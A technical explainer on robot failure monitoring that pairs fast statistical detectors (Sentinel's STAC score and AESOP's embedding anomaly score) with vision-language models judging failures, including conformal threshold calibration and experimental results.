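# Pairing fast statistical failure detectors with vision-language models that judge robot failures

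## Robot failure monitors and calibrated alarms

A robot failure monitor is a program that runs beside a robot's controller and raises an alarm when the robot is failing at its task. In this field, the controllers are learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and other sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers usually train them by imitation, on recordings of people steering the robot through the task. Some policies learn only one task, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) can follow many different written instructions. Engineers build a VLA by extending a vision-language model (VLM) to output robot actions. A VLM takes images or video with text and answers in text.

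Learned policies fail often enough to need monitoring. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, reports success rates of 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes that VLAs remain highly sensitive to small changes in factors such as the shape and position of objects, the lighting and the phrasing of the instruction. More training data helps, but Agia argues that a robot in an everyday setting will eventually meet a situation that causes it to make an error, however much data the policy was trained on.

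Many current policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, at each decision. The robot executes only the first part of the chunk before the policy predicts a new one from the latest camera image. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used chunks of 16 actions, of which the robot executed 4 or 8 before replanning. Consecutive chunks therefore overlap by 12 or 8 actions, and the two predictions for those moments can be compared. The policies in these experiments also sample their actions at random from a learned distribution. The same scene can yield a plan that passes an obstacle on the left or one that passes it on the right, both good, so a single surprising action is weak evidence of failure.

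A rollout, or episode, is one complete attempt at the task. It succeeds if the robot completes the task within a time limit and fails otherwise. At any moment during a rollout, a runtime monitor must output "ok" or "failure" using only the observations and actions up to that moment. This is harder than grading a finished video because a slow robot halfway through the task can look much like one that is stuck.

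### Erratic and task-progress failures

Agia, Sinha and colleagues divide failures into two kinds and built their monitor, Sentinel, around this division. In an erratic failure, the policy's planned actions keep contradicting each other. For example, when a robot has to reach past a glass on a kitchen table, one chunk of actions may go around the glass on the left, the next on the right, and the next on the left again, so that the arm jitters between the two routes until it knocks the glass over. In a task-progress failure, the policy acts consistently but does not advance the task. One task in their experiments is to hide a white box under a blanket, and a failing policy may lay the blanket down smoothly in the wrong place. Because the motion looks normal, a monitor can detect this mistake only if it has some understanding of the instruction.

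The jittering arm can tip the glass within a fraction of a second, and an alarm after that is of little use. The fast tier of a monitoring system, which detects erratic failures, therefore has to compute a score at every control step and raise an alarm as soon as the score passes a threshold, so the score must be quick to compute. The misplaced blanket stays where it is, but recognising the mistake requires a stretch of video and a description of the task. This is work for a VLM, the slow tier, whose answer, usually "ok" or "failure", is called its verdict. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Agia and colleagues queried over the internet in 2024, took 14.0 seconds on average to respond, which is soon enough for the blanket but far too late for the glass.

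But calm behaviour is only a rough guide to low urgency. A robot that steadily sets a plastic bowl on a hot stove is behaving consistently, yet 14 seconds is too long to wait for a verdict. Agia and colleagues make the stronger claim that task-progress failures are likely to unfold over longer times and need no urgent intervention, though they concede that their two categories may not be exhaustive.

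### Counting errors by the rollout

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which a monitor raises at least one alarm. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which it raises at least one alarm, and the remaining failed rollouts are misses. Detection time is when the first alarm occurs in a failed rollout. Many papers call the detection rate the "true positive rate" and report a "true negative rate", which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

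These definitions require only one label per rollout, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. But an alarm in the first second counts as a very quick detection even if the rollout doesn't go wrong until the twentieth. Missed failures have no detection time, so the average covers only the failures that the monitor caught, and a monitor that catches just the early, obvious ones can look faster than one that catches every failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) evaluates a VLA failure detector on individual time steps as well as whole rollouts, and compares the detected onset of failure with the true one.

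The whole rollout is still the right unit for measuring false alarms, because a single alarm is enough to stop the robot. A rate per time step can be badly misleading. Suppose a monitor checks the robot 60 times in a rollout, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check. If the checks were independent, it would interrupt 45% of all successful rollouts. But each moment resembles the one before, so the checks are correlated, and the true figure could be anywhere between 1% and 60%. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out more generally, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, that standard calibration methods give no joint guarantee over the correlated steps of one trajectory.

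The remedy is to reduce each rollout to its highest score at any step, because calibration requires independent samples. Steps within a rollout depend on each other, but separate rollouts can be independent. The monitor raises an alarm during a rollout exactly when the rollout's highest score exceeds the threshold. In Sentinel, the fast score is a running sum of nonnegative terms, so the highest score is the last one.

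### The conformal threshold

Run the policy until it has produced M successful rollouts and write down the highest score of each. These rollouts are the calibration set. Now let the robot succeed once more. If nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the old ones, its score is equally likely to land at any of the M + 1 places in the joint ranking, leaving ties aside. Put the threshold at the calibration score of rank r, counted from the lowest. The new score stays at or below the threshold exactly when its place in the joint ranking is r or lower, which has probability r/(M + 1). The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1 − r/(M + 1). To hold it to a target rate d, the rank must be at least (M + 1)(1 − d), and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is

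r = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − d)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The score at that rank is the conformal threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the same rule in general form. It works for any score and requires no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution.

With M = 50 and d = 5%, the product is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to a rank of 49. The threshold is therefore the second-highest of the 50 scores, and the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. The "+ 1" in the formula matters with so few scores. Without it, the threshold would be the plain 95th percentile, which is the 48th-lowest score, and the chance of a false alarm would be 3/51, or 5.9%, above the 5% target.

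The rule also sets a minimum number of calibration rollouts. The rank cannot exceed M, the number of scores, so M must be at least 1/d − 1. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 rollouts, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. With 18, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to rank 19 out of 18. No finite threshold then guarantees the target, so the monitor can guarantee it only by never raising an alarm. Robot experiments do run into this limit. Agia and colleagues calibrated on 50 rollouts for each simulated task but on only 10 for their real robot, where the strongest available guarantee is 1/11, or 9.1%, whatever percentile the experimenter chooses.

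*SAFE* varies the alarm threshold over the course of a rollout, following the typical scores of successful rollouts at each stage. It still bounds the chance that a successful rollout ever triggers an alarm.

### What the guarantee covers

The 3.9% in the example is an average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. If its 50 rollouts are unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low for as long as the robot uses it. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the exact spread. Across calibration sets, the share of new successes that stay below the threshold follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 49 and 2 in this example. This implies that 28% of calibration sets of this size leave a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 3% leave one above 10%. *Conformal Prediction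 via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes the mean of this distribution, which the usual guarantee controls, from the tail, which determines how often an engineer draws an unlucky calibration set.

The table works this out for a 5% target and four sizes of calibration set, assuming scores without ties.

| Successful rollouts | Rank of the threshold | False-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets | Chance that one calibration set leaves a rate above 10% |
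|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no valid rank; highest score used | 9.1% | 35% |
| 19 | 19 | 5.0% | 14% |
| 50 | 49 | 3.9% | 3% |
| 200 | 191 | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Going from 19 rollouts to 200 leaves the average where it was. What the extra rollouts buy is protection against a bad draw.

All of this assumes that the new successful rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, meaning that shuffling it in among them would not change the probabilities. A new kitchen or different lighting can break this assumption. *SAFECAST* (2026), which studies failure detection under such shifts, says the assumption often fails in robotics. *SAFE* calibrates on familiar tasks and then tests on unfamiliar ones, where the theory does not guarantee the nominal rate.

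Exchangeability can also fail in less obvious ways. Agia and colleagues tried to save effort by calibrating on the human demonstrations the policy had learned from, instead of on the policy's own successes. False alarms rose significantly because the policy drifts into situations that the demonstrations do not contain. The team also removed from the calibration set any rollouts in which the robot succeeded but behaved unacceptably, such as by jittering. This is sensible, since the monitor would otherwise treat jitter as normal. But the bound on false alarms then strictly covers only acceptable successes, while the results still count an alarm on a jittery success as false.

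The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Even a monitor whose score was random noise would satisfy it. With 50 calibration rollouts, that monitor would raise an alarm in about 4% of successes and about 4% of failures. How many failures a monitor catches depends on how well its score separates failures from successes, which experimenters have to measure.

Bounding the rate of missed failures requires recorded failures. Sinha and colleagues do this for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Their monitor is meant to detect when the camera-based position estimate becomes unreliable, and they calibrate it on the moment each recorded fault begins. For a 5% bound on misses they need more than 19 recorded faults, nearly the same number as before, but having too few now has the opposite effect, because the monitor can then meet its target only by alarming all the time. The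 bound also loosens as the faults met in use differ more from the recorded ones. This is a serious obstacle for a household robot, because failures are expensive to stage and the most important ones may be of a kind nobody has recorded.

### Connecting a fast and a slow tier

The fast tier can either run alongside the slow one or trigger it. In Sentinel, the score and the VLM monitor the rollout on separate schedules, and an alarm from either one stops the robot. In the triggered design, the VLM examines the situation only after the score passes its threshold.

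Running the two detectors side by side suits the blanket example because the VLM can still flag the misplaced blanket when the fast score stays low. The drawback is that the VLM is also queried in rollouts where nothing is wrong, although the queries can be few. Agia and colleagues used two per rollout. The conformal bound covers only the fast tier. The VLM adds false alarms, and Agia and colleagues make no claim about the combined rate. Bounding a model's verdict requires separate methods.

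A triggered design saves those queries, and the slow tier can dismiss harmless alarms from the fast tier. If the robot stops only when the slow tier confirms an alarm, every stop requires a fast alarm first, so the fast tier's bound on false alarms also holds for the whole system. But a failure that never raises the fast score never reaches the language model, so the system can't catch the blanket unless the fast score responds to something other than jitter. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits for the slow tier, and stopping may not be safe. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that loses its camera-based perception and lands at once, possibly on a road. Their controller therefore keeps a route to a safe landing place open throughout the flight, even before any alarm.

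## Sentinel: an action-consistency score beside a video-reading model

Agia and colleagues presented Sentinel at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2024. Setting it up requires successful rollouts and a written description of the task, but no recorded failures. All the experiments used diffusion policies, networks that refine random noise into a chunk of actions in 100 small steps. The same network produces different chunks from different noise, and the fast tier uses this variation.

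### The action-consistency score

The fast tier's score is called STAC, short for "statistical measures of temporal action consistency". Agia and colleagues reason that a policy which plans 16 actions ahead works as if it contained a model of how the scene will respond to the first few. If the scene responds as expected, the policy's next plans will closely resemble its previous ones over the time steps they share. But if a box is larger than any in training and its lid stops the arm early, the next camera image differs from what the policy had planned for, and the new plans diverge from the old.

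STAC samples a batch of chunks at every decision and compares the new batch with the old one. Comparing single chunks would not work, because even a healthy policy samples at random among several good plans. Agia and colleagues used batches of 256 on the two tasks where the policy's good plans vary most, and 32 on the other two.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of samples lie. Let a and a′ be two plans from the old batch and b and b′ two plans from the new one, each cut down to the overlapping actions. The similarity of any two plans x and y is

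s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β),

which equals 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant β sets how quickly it falls. The discrepancy between the batches is

D = E[s(a, a′)] + E[s(b, b′)] − 2 E[s(a, b)],

where E means the average over pairs of plans. The formula adds the similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the similarity between them.

Suppose, as a simplification, that every plan passes an obstacle on the left or on the right, with similarity 1 between plans on the same side and 0 between plans on opposite sides. If both batches are half left and half right, all three averages are 0.5 and D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The policy has not settled on a side, but its plans are consistent from one batch to the next, so they add nothing to the STAC score. If the old batch is all left and the new one all right, D is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the largest possible value.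 A policy that keeps switching sides adds another 2 to the score at every switch.

In the intermediate case, where the old batch is half left and half right and the new one is all left, D is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, although the policy has only settled on one of two good routes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) object in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that STAC typically registers high uncertainty when a policy chooses between valid behaviours. Calibration partly compensates, because successful rollouts also contain such moments and their scores raise the threshold, but the higher threshold makes the alarm less responsive to real trouble.

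Comparing whole batches seems worth the computation. Agia and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the distance from the chunk the robot was executing to the nearest chunk in the new batch. In a box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar size, it raised false alarms in 73% of successful rollouts, against 7% for STAC. The choice of statistical distance mattered much less. Two versions based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how distributions differ, also reached an accuracy above 90% on the same task.

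STAC also detected fewer failures when the robot replanned more often in PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. It detected 95% of failures when the robot executed 8 actions before replanning, 78% with 4 actions, and 61% with 2. Agia and colleagues attribute this to how little the scene changes in two steps, so even a failing policy's successive plans look alike. Making a robot replan more often, perhaps to make it more responsive, may therefore weaken its monitor.

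Sampling the batch in parallel on a graphics processor adds little overhead for the small policies in these experiments, but more for a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) proposes a consistency score that needs only one action sample per step.

### From a single comparison to an alarm

STAC sums the discrepancies from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold. It can therefore detect a policy that is slightly less consistent than usual throughout, as with a steady jitter, even if no single comparison stands out. It can also detect a policy that contradicts itself more often than usual.

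Summing can delay the alarm, however. The threshold is close to the largest total that a successful rollout accumulates, so even a burst of contradictory plans in the first few seconds must bring the sum to about that total before the alarm sounds. On boxes of unfamiliar size, STAC raised its alarm an average of 14.7 seconds into rollouts that could last at most 24 seconds. The labels don't include when each failure began, so the length of the delay is unknown. The alarm can come late even though the score is quick to compute. For example, an arm jittering beside a glass could knock it over long before the sum reaches the threshold.

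A running sum also grows with the length of the rollout. Successful rollouts end when the robot finishes, while failed ones usually run to the time limit, so some detections might reflect duration alone. The experiments suggest this effect is minor. Agia and colleagues summed other scores the same way, including the plain variance of the sampled actions. On the box-closing task, the variance detected only 26% of failures, while STAC detected 99%.

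### The proof and the ten-rollout gap

The same sum makes the false-alarm bound easy to prove. Call the running sum at time t η_t, the threshold γ, and the end of a new successful rollout T. If the robot replans every k steps and no discrepancy is negative, then

η_0 ≤ η_k ≤ η_2k ≤ … ≤ η_T.

Suppose the sum exceeds γ at some moment. It can never fall back, so the final sum η_T also exceeds γ. Conversely, if the final sum exceeds γ, the monitor has raised an alarm by the end at the latest. "At least one alarm during the rollout" and "a final sum above the threshold" are therefore the same event, and for a target rate d

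P(η_t > γ for some t ≤ T) = P(η_T > γ) ≤ d.

The inequality is the conformal rule applied to the final sums of the calibration rollouts.

The proof requires that the discrepancies are never negative. The maximum mean discrepancy meets this condition if its averages include each plan's comparison with itself. The exact Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative either, but an estimate of it from a finite batch can be, which could make the sum fall. An engineer who uses this estimate can repair the proof by calibrating on the sum's highest value in each rollout instead of its last.

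The proof applies only to new successes under the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. Agia and colleagues note that no method could guarantee a low false-alarm rate on successes in unfamiliar conditions without either recorded failures or assumptions about those conditions. In the box-closing task, the rate was still only slightly above the 5% target, at 6% on familiar boxes and 7% on unfamiliar ones. Agia and colleagues attribute such deviations to the small number of repetitions they could run, since the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

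The ten calibration rollouts on the real robot were too few to guarantee the 5% target for false alarms. Even the weaker bound of 1/11, or 9.1%, holds only if the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Agia and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile, which many statistics packages would place between the two highest scores. A threshold there allows a false-alarm rate of anywhere from 9.1% to 18.2%.

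Just nine more successful rollouts would have fixed this by bringing the calibration set to the minimum of 19. In testing, STAC raised one false alarm in ten successful rollouts. That is too few rollouts to pin down the true false-alarm rate, for which an exact 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45%.

### What the video model receives

The slow tier sends a VLM the video of the rollout so far, at about one frame per second, with a prompt that tells it to act as the robot's runtime monitor. The prompt includes the task description, the time limit and the elapsed time. The model can compare the two times to estimate whether a slow robot will finish in time at its present pace.

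Agia and colleagues wrote detailed task descriptions to tell the model what counts as correct. For the box-closing task, they specified where the box stands, that the two arms should push up both side lids before folding up the back lid, and that the grippers should not grasp the lids. For the chair task, they specified a fairly straight push, without rotation, that tucks the seat properly under a round table.

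The prompt then asks the model to work through four steps:

1. Write questions whose answers would fully describe the motion of the robot and of every object that matters to the task.
2. Answer those questions with fine visual detail.
3. Use the answers and the elapsed time to analyse whether the robot is making enough progress.
4. Give the verdict, "ok" or "failure".

Agia and colleagues found that models described the video more accurately, and judged it better, when the models wrote their own questions than when an engineer supplied them. The prompt also tells the model to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in the time left. The model cannot abstain, so when it is unsure it must use its best judgement to pick one of the two words.

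The monitor could query the model at every decision without making the robot wait, but Agia and colleagues queried it only twice per rollout. The scene changes little from one decision to the next, so frequent queries would mostly return the same verdict, and each query to a commercial model costs money.

### What each detector caught

Agia and colleagues tested the detectors on three simulated tasks and one real one. They produced failures by changing the objects' sizes or starting positions beyond anything in the policy's training demonstrations. They recorded the rollouts, then ran the detectors on the recordings.

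In PushT, a rollout succeeds when the block covers more than 90% of its target within 300 steps. The policy usually fails by leaving the block on the target in the wrong orientation. STAC detected 95% of failures and raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of successes, even though this error sounds like a task-progress failure. It probably worked because the stuck policy keeps revising its plans. STAC was the only fast detector to average more than 90% correct across successes and failures. The variance of the sampled actions was a poor detector because a policy with several good options produces varied actions whether it is succeeding or failing.

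In Close Box, two mobile robots fold up the three lids of a box. Agia and colleagues assembled two sets of rollouts for this task, one in which the policy mostly fails erratically, for example by colliding with the lids, and one in which it mostly fails by not making progress. In Cover Object, the blanket task, the policy typically fails by letting go of the cloth before it reaches the box. In Push Chair, a real one-armed mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. Its policy learned from only 15 videos of people doing the task, and the test used 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts.

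The table gives results for each detector on its own. The rates for the simulated tasks combine familiar and unfamiliar conditions, while the times are averages over the unfamiliar conditions, where most failures happened.

| Task | Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | STAC | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | GPT-4o | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
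| Close Box, mainly task-progress failures | STAC | 65% | 3% | 9.1 s |
| Close Box, mainly task-progress failures | GPT-4o | 88% | 11% | 22.0 s |
| Cover Object, task-progress failures | STAC | 12% | 7% | 7.7 s |
| Cover Object, task-progress failures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, vote of three prompts | 85% | 7% | 12.0 s |
| Push Chair, real robot | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Push Chair, real robot | GPT-4o | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |

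As the division into two kinds of failure predicts, STAC caught nearly every failure in the erratic Close Box set but only 12% in Cover Object, where the policy lays the cloth down smoothly in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues left the gripper's open-or-close command out of the comparison because it is a yes-or-no value. This may have made Cover Object even harder, since the policy fails there by opening the gripper too early. Including the command would help only if the policy were inconsistent about when to let go.

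The two kinds of failure are less distinct than their names suggest. STAC caught 65% of failures in the Close Box set meant to consist mainly of task-progress failures, and GPT-4o caught 77% of the erratic failures, though Agia and colleagues describe these as visually subtle.

STAC's lead over other fast scores also depends on the task. In the erratic Close Box set, its overall accuracy was 96%, compared with 94% for a score based on the diffusion policy's training loss and 95% for one based on how well the policy can reconstruct its new actions from the previous camera image. Scores that measure how unfamiliar the scene looks did far worse in this set, because they raised an alarm in every successful rollout with an unfamiliar box. In PushT, however, unfamiliar scenes tended to go with failure, and a score of this kind performed well.

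Push Chair is the only test on a real robot, and each rollout changes a rate by ten percentage points. GPT-4o caught one more failure than STAC and raised one fewer false alarm. Agia and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better than in simulation because real camera images are closer to its training data. That is plausible, but with zero false alarms in ten successful rollouts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%.

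### When the verdict arrives

The slow tier's detection times leave out the wait for an answer. On Cover Object, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and, with one of its prompts, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all have a detection time of 5.60 seconds in familiar conditions. Three models from different companies would not respond in the same time to the hundredth of a second, so the figure must be the point in the recording at which the query was due. The second query evidently came at 12.0 seconds.

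GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to respond, longer than a whole Cover Object rollout, which lasts at most 13 seconds. In Close Box it flagged failures at 21 to 22 seconds on average, not counting this wait, so its verdict would have arrived at about 35 seconds, well after the robot's 24 seconds had ended. In Cover Object, the vote of three Claude prompts detected failures only at the last query, about a second before the end.

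The slow tier's rates therefore measure how well a model grades a nearly complete video. They are weak evidence of whether it could have stopped the robot in time. The delay matters less in the blanket example, since a misplaced blanket stays misplaced, and on longer tasks 14 seconds would be a smaller share of the total time. But the delay supports Römer and colleagues' complaint that monitoring with VLMs is inherently slow and cannot predict failures early. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

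### How the choice of model changes the verdict

Agia and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as slow tiers. They also tested each model with only the latest image instead of the video. The next table lists the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, for the Close Box set, where the failures are mainly task-progress failures.

| Model and input | Close Box: detected / false alarms | Cover Object: detected / false alarms |
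|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, video | 88% / 11% | 100% / 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video | 98% / 43% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, video | 81% / 69% | 79% / 16% |
| GPT-4o, single image | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, single image | 96% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, single image | 81% / 94% | 71% / 18% |

With a single image, the models almost never answered "ok" correctly, except for Claude on Cover Object. In Close Box, the last image shows a white box and two robot arms, and the models could not tell from it whether the lids had been folded in or had never been there. They answered "failure" because the time was up. More detailed questions about the lids barely helped. The high detection rates in these rows are not evidence that the models can recognize failures, since a monitor that always answers "failure" would also catch every one.

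Video helped in Close Box, most of all with GPT-4o. But the ranking of the models reversed between the two tasks. GPT-4o performed best in Close Box but was nearly useless in Cover Object, where it flagged 95% of the successful rollouts as failures. Claude performed best in Cover Object, but its overall accuracy in Close Box was 61%, one point higher than always answering "failure" would have scored. Gemini's scores in Cover Object were identical to those of a monitor that always answers "failure".

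Agia and colleagues find the reversal hard to explain. In the models' answers, they saw that Claude and Gemini often mistook closed lids for open ones in Close Box, while GPT-4o and Gemini misread the videos in Cover Object. For Close Box, they suggest that the weaker models may give too much weight to the last few of each video's 20 or 30 frames, and that GPT-4o may have seen more images like these simulated ones in training.

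All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform, and researchers have since tested newer models as judges of robot failure. The need to check a model on the task at hand depends less on its age, because a model that does well on one task can fail completely on another that looks no harder. Engineers can measure a VLM's false alarms using the same successful rollouts that calibrate STAC, and those rollouts alone would have ruled out GPT-4o for Cover Object.

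### The vote of three prompts

Even Claude raised false alarms in 16% of successful Cover Object rollouts. Agia and colleagues reduced this rate by asking it three times with different prompts and taking the majority verdict. One was the standard prompt, another added a video of a successful rollout for comparison, and the third added images of how the scene should look at the end. None of these prompts requires a recorded failure.

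| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cover Object | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 79% | 16% | 82% |
| With a video of a success | 94% | 23% | 85% |
| With images of the goal | 76% | 7% | 86% |
| Majority of the three | 85% | 7% | 90% |

Adding the example video to the prompt made the model more likely to judge a rollout a failure, so it caught more failures but raised more false alarms. Adding the goal images cut false alarms by more than half but slightly reduced detection. The vote kept the low false-alarm rate of the goal images and recovered much of the lost detection, though it still missed more failures than the prompt with the example video.

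Agia and colleagues argue that if each prompt is fairly accurate, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single prompt. The gain depends on whether the prompts make their mistakes on different rollouts. If their errors were independent, the rates in the table imply that the vote would detect 93% of failures and raise false alarms on 6% of successful rollouts. The actual false-alarm rate was close, at 7%, but the vote detected only 85% of failures. The prompts seem to miss some of the same failures, as one would expect when a single model processes the same video three times. The evidence is thin, though, because the samples are small. The published percentages fit 34 failed rollouts and 44 successful ones, so the shortfall in detection is about three rollouts, and the drop in false alarms from 16% to 7% is four.

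### Why either alarm is enough

Sentinel combines its two detectors with the OR rule, so an alarm from either one stops the robot. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the detectors' false-alarm rates add up, and they give several reasons for accepting this.

Each detector is designed to catch failures that the other misses, so the OR rule treats both kinds of failure as equally important. Weighting one detector above the other would require recorded failures to set the weights, and weights that suit those failures might do badly on new ones. The rule also makes the system easy to understand. If both detectors have low false-alarm rates, the combination will too, and an engineer can see which of them raised an alarm. The two detectors run at very different speeds, but under the OR rule neither has to wait for the other, so a slow network connection to the VLM cannot delay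 an alarm from STAC.

The last reason is hard to dispute for a system that has to react quickly to jitter. The argument about weights is weaker, because the OR rule is also a choice of weights, and recorded failures might show that it is a bad one. Römer and colleagues choose the AND rule for two statistical scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertain actions. They do so because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene and successful rollouts also contain moments of uncertainty, so neither signal alone is good evidence of failure. The pairing of STAC and a VLM is different, because a robot that smoothly misplaces an object may never raise the STAC score.

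Across the task-progress failures in Close Box and Cover Object, STAC alone caught 44%. Sentinel caught 93%, with a false alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. The 93% figure comes from using GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude for Cover Object. Agia and colleagues appear to have chosen each model based on its results on the same rollouts, in which case the figure somewhat overstates Sentinel's performance. With the models swapped, the system would have raised far too many false alarms in both tasks.

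Agia and colleagues prove nothing about the combined detector, because the VLM is a black box. They suggest calibrating the VLM's verdicts with conformal methods or calibrating both detectors jointly. Agia's Stanford thesis of March 2026 includes Sentinel, with the same experiments and the same 2024 models. He again offers no formal guarantee that Sentinel will detect failures, warns that the union of the two detectors may raise more false alarms, and leaves better ways of combining them to future work.

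## AESOP: a fast anomaly alarm that starts a slower language-model judgement

Unlike Sentinel, AESOP runs its slow tier, a language model, only when a fast alarm triggers it. The alarm compares the scene with the robot's past experience. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues designed AESOP for drones and cars, which keep moving while the model generates its answer (*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, 2024). They therefore made this delay part of the planner's control problem.

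### Anomalies and failures

In AESOP, an anomaly is an observation unlike those the robot recorded while it was working reliably, and it need not be dangerous. In one test flight, the fast tier raised an alarm over a keyboard on the floor because the drone had never recorded one, and the language model correctly let the drone continue to its landing site. In another flight, a second drone was standing on the landing site. The recorded scenes included drones on the ground but not on the landing site, and this anomaly required a change of plan.

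Sinha and colleagues focus on hazards that depend on what a scene means. A drone may have a precise estimate of a rooftop landing pad's position but still have to stay away because the building is on fire. A monitor that checks only the position estimate would raise no alarm.

A robot can also fail without any anomaly. If a policy misplaces a familiar blanket, the list of objects in view may be much the same as in a successful rollout, so AESOP's score would probably stay low. The method is better suited to detecting hazards in the surroundings than mistakes by the policy, but it can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong.

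### How the fast tier scores a scene

OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts free-text labels, lists the objects in the camera image and where they lie, such as on the ground or on the landing site. The program inserts this list into a fixed text that describes the robot, its task and the monitor's job. This text matters because an object's label alone does not capture what the object means for this robot and task. A language model converts the whole text into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

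Before deployment, the engineer computes embeddings e₁, e₂, … of normal scenes and stores them. The score of a new scene with embedding e is then

s(e) = −max over i of (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they turn apart. The maximum selects the most similar stored scene, and the minus sign gives unfamiliar scenes higher scores. For example, a scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.80 scores −0.80, which is higher, and so more anomalous, than the −0.98 it would score with a similarity of 0.98. Most of the experiments used the five closest scenes instead of one.

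To set the alarm threshold, the program scores each stored scene as if it were new, comparing it only with the other stored scenes. Otherwise, every scene would match itself perfectly and score −1. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these leave-one-out scores. With 1,000 stored scenes, it is the 950th-lowest score, and the 50 scenes ranked above it would raise an alarm if none ties with it.

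The threshold is an empirical percentile without a proved bound on false alarms. Sinha and colleagues leave conformal guarantees to future work. The missing "+ 1" correction would hardly matter with so many scenes, but the percentile also applies to single observations rather than whole flights. AESOP can check about ten observations per second, so if 5% of normal observations exceed the threshold, it would raise one false alarm every two seconds on average, though probably in bursts.

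A false alarm is less disruptive here than in Sentinel because it starts a query instead of stopping the robot. But if the language model dismisses an alarm about an object that stays in view, the object can trigger the alarm again. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn from dismissed alarms to avoid a second query.

### Comparison with GPT-4 as an anomaly detector

Sinha and colleagues compared this score with asking GPT-4 directly whether a scene is anomalous. They wrote text-only scenarios for a warehouse robot, a self-driving taxi and an air taxi. The air taxi was the hardest case, with 18,400 scenarios and some subtle distinctions, such as counting a flying bird as normal but a swarming flock as an anomaly.

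| Method, air-taxi scenarios | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings from Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 94% |
| Embeddings from MPNet, 110 million parameters | 93% |
| Embeddings from OpenAI's Ada 002 | 85% |
| GPT-4, reasoning before it answers | 86% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 75% |

MPNet, which is small enough to run on a drone, beat GPT-4 by seven points, but the comparison favored the embedding detectors. They had stored 80% of the normal scenarios, which together contained nearly every normal object and combination, and an anomaly in this test is by definition something unlike them. GPT-4 had to guess what the air taxi usually encounters. The result is good evidence that a monitor benefits from a record of the robot's own experience, but it does not show that a small model is better at judging danger.

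A second comparison used images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The anomalies were a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, both modelled on real errors by self-driving cars. With 5% false alarms, Mistral's embeddings detected 95% of anomalous observations and MPNet's detected 69%. GPT-4 detected 74% with 19% false alarms when it answered immediately from a list of objects. The version of GPT-4 that accepts images detected 89% with 10% false alarms when it reasoned before answering.

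The embedding results depend on a correct list of objects, which Sinha and colleagues obtained by correcting the object detector's output. Mistral's accuracy was at most 70% with the uncorrected output, compared with 94% after correction. The detector, OWL-ViT, was trained on photographs and often labelled a simulated stop sign as "an image of a stop sign", which would have been the correct description of the billboard. It might do better on real photographs, but this experiment cannot measure by how much.

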